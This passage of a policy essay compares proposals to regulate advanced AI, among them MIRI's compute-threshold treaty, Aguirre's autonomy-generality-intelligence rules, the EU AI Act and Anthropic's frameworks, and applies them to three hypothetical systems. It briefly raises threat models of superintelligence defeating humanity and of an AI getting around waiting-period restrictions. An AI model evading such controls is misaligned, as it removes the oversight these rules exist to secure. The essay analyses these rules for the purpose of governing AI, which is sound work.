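If liability cut the 80% to 40%, the overall risk would fall from 5.1% to 2.6%. But liability can have this effect only if companies can build something nearly as useful that isn't an agent. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that great capability brings steering, companies can't do that, and the way to get fewer dangerous agents is to build less capable AI.

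### The book's ban

The draft treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes the second approach. Article II of the treaty defines artificial superintelligence as any AI whose mental abilities so far exceed ours that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity." This includes an AI that would never use that ability.

If superintelligence is defined as AI that could defeat us, it would be circular to argue from that definition that superintelligence could defeat us. The definition is less of a problem in a treaty, which only has to identify the machines it bans. But no inspector could safely test for this ability, so the treaty limits computing power instead. It presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence.

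*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed version for MIRI. It would require approval and monitoring for any training run above 10^22 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and ban runs above 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* adds a ban on giving an existing model more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

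Nobody could keep AI chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, a common type, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do about 10^15 operations per second, so 16 running at full speed would take about a week to reach the number of operations that requires monitoring and about two years to reach the number that is banned. The book itself suggested a limit of eight chips.

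In Reason, Chilson calls the book's measures "astoundingly casual authoritarianism". He objects especially to restricting research and to bombing rogue data centres even at the risk of nuclear war. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarianism, but they think a race to superintelligence is riskier. They would restrict research because better algorithms let developers build more capable AI with the same computing power.

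The ban would certainly stop some harmless projects. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, was not superintelligent, but training it took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low on purpose because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous. A large enough version of Bengio's Scientist AI would also be illegal, even if it had no goals.

However, people could still use existing models. The treaty's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes techniques like prompting, which don't change a model's weights. So a company could give an existing model control of its bank accounts without any of the training the treaty limits. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that they aren't trying to prevent bank fraud.

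### Aguirre's three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes restricting systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. He describes intelligence as the ability to plan and carry out activities that bring about futures more in line with a set of goals, which includes steering as clearly as the book's definition does. But in his rules, he uses "intelligence" to mean competence at cognitive tasks and lists autonomy separately. So a person can include steering in the definition of intelligence and still write rules that separate the two.

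His requirements depend on how many of the three properties a system has to a high degree:

| Strong in | Example | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| One | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Nothing before training; perhaps show that it is safe before release |
| Two | A brilliant general system that only answers questions | Register before training; show that it is safe and pass independent audits before release |
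| All three | An AI that could run a company by itself | Get a safety plan approved before training; guarantee limits on the risk before release |

Developers of systems with all three would also face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they weren't careless. They could avoid strict liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive.

It may be hard to show that a very capable system is passive. Aguirre says a passive system must have very little ability to act "even under modest modification", but a short program can turn a good question-answerer into an agent. He concedes that pushing hard on one of the properties tends to raise the others, so he adds a ban on any model that takes more than 10^27 FLOP to train or runs at more than 10^20 FLOP per second.

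Aguirre's limit on training is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that only four name a threshold, and their bans start at between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. Training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have been illegal under MIRI's proposal, but under Aguirre's its developer would only have had to report it and meet the requirements for a system with its properties.

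Aguirre's test could miss an agent made of several parts. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's planning with one system that predicts earnings, another that proposes plans, a third that predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth that divides the plan into tasks. None of them aims to make the company rich, but together they do what an agent would do. Inspectors might find nothing worrying in any one part, so they would have to test the whole arrangement.

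### Definitions based on performance

In October 2025, a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people signed the statement. It describes superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

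It is a campaign demand, not a draft law, so it includes no method for checking this. A ban based on its wording could cover a machine that understands everything but has no goals. It could also miss a machine that is better than everyone at hacking and designing AI but bad at writing novels, even though that machine might be far more dangerous. Malo Bourgon of MIRI admits in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) that there is no single standard definition of superintelligence.

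OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition requires autonomy, so a mathematics model that solved famous open problems by answering prompts wouldn't qualify. A large collection of obedient office agents that could do most people's jobs would meet the definition, even if none of them was dangerous.

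The charter used this definition in OpenAI's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, another safety-conscious project if it came close to building such systems first. Aguirre mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined general intelligence very differently, as AI that makes OpenAI $100 billion. That definition would include a sufficiently popular chatbot and exclude a superintelligence that gave away its services.

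### The EU's law and Amodei's proposals

The EU's AI Act covers systems that operate "with varying levels of autonomy" and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs, including predictions and decisions. It can therefore cover a system that only predicts, or a spam filter. For most systems, the duties depend on what people use them for, such as screening job applicants.

The Act has additional rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a general-purpose model has this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can add other models after considering, among other things, how autonomous they are and what tools they can use. Aguirre complains that the Act exempts military AI and restricts the deployment of superintelligence in the EU but not its development. A company could therefore build a dangerous agent elsewhere and use it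 only in its own laboratory.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants rules that apply before a company uses a model internally. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists his proposals of November 30, 2026. They include risk assessments before training, independent tests that could lead the government to block a model, evaluators working inside companies, and minimum safety standards. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build a stronger one.

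That waiting period restricts one thing a model may do, not how capable it may be. It makes sense if a company can own an extremely capable model and reliably keep it away from AI research for three months. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would get around such restrictions will think the waiting period comes too late.

According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's earlier framework, from June 2026, would apply to developers who train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A small company could therefore train a very dangerous model and be exempt. Anthropic wants to eventually base the thresholds on what models can do, because it expects dangerous models to need less and less computing power.

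Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* supports much of the November plan but doubts that the risk assessments and tests will constrain companies. Mowshowitz thinks an uncooperative company could easily game the reports, and says Anthropic itself has written one safety framework to satisfy a California law and another that it actually uses.

Congressman Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, says, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." Amodei could agree with that sentence and still build Anthropic's next model, because he thinks people will be able to control it. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that the company would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. A law that used only Casar's words would leave a court to settle the whole dispute about AI risk.

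### Three systems under four sets of rules

Suppose regulators have to deal with these three systems:

- *The oracle* is a general system that took 10^26 FLOP to train. It knows more than any expert, but it only answers questions and has no goals.
- *The treasurer* is an existing model that a company has just connected to its bank accounts, with no new training.
- *The prodigy* is an autonomous agent with expert skills in many fields. A small start-up with clever algorithms trained it using only 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

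| | Oracle | Treasurer | Prodigy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement | Illegal | Allowed | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Aguirre's rules | Must register and show that it is safe | Must show that it is safe, with guarantees if it matches experts | Needs approval before training |
| EU AI Act | Additional duties because of its size | Depends on the exact use | No additional duties unless the Commission adds it |
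| Anthropic's June framework | Covered if the developer is rich enough | No new duties for the company using it | Exempt |

MIRI's agreement places the strictest limits on the oracle, which is probably the least dangerous of the three systems. The prodigy is probably the most dangerous, but Anthropic's framework does not cover it. Aguirre's rules handle the three best, but someone has to judge how autonomous and intelligent each system is, and developers will have reasons to dispute those judgments. The prodigy might also escape strict liability under his rules, because he would exempt models that use little computing power.

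Regulators can count FLOP much more easily than they can measure autonomy, and a company can add autonomy after an inspection. If the company keeps the model's weights on its own computers, regulators can at least check what it has connected the model to. If it publishes the weights, anyone can give the model new tools, and Aguirre thinks we should assume that people will remove any safeguards they can. So even someone who is sure that understanding and acting can be separated has a reason to limit the training of models whose weights companies plan to publish.
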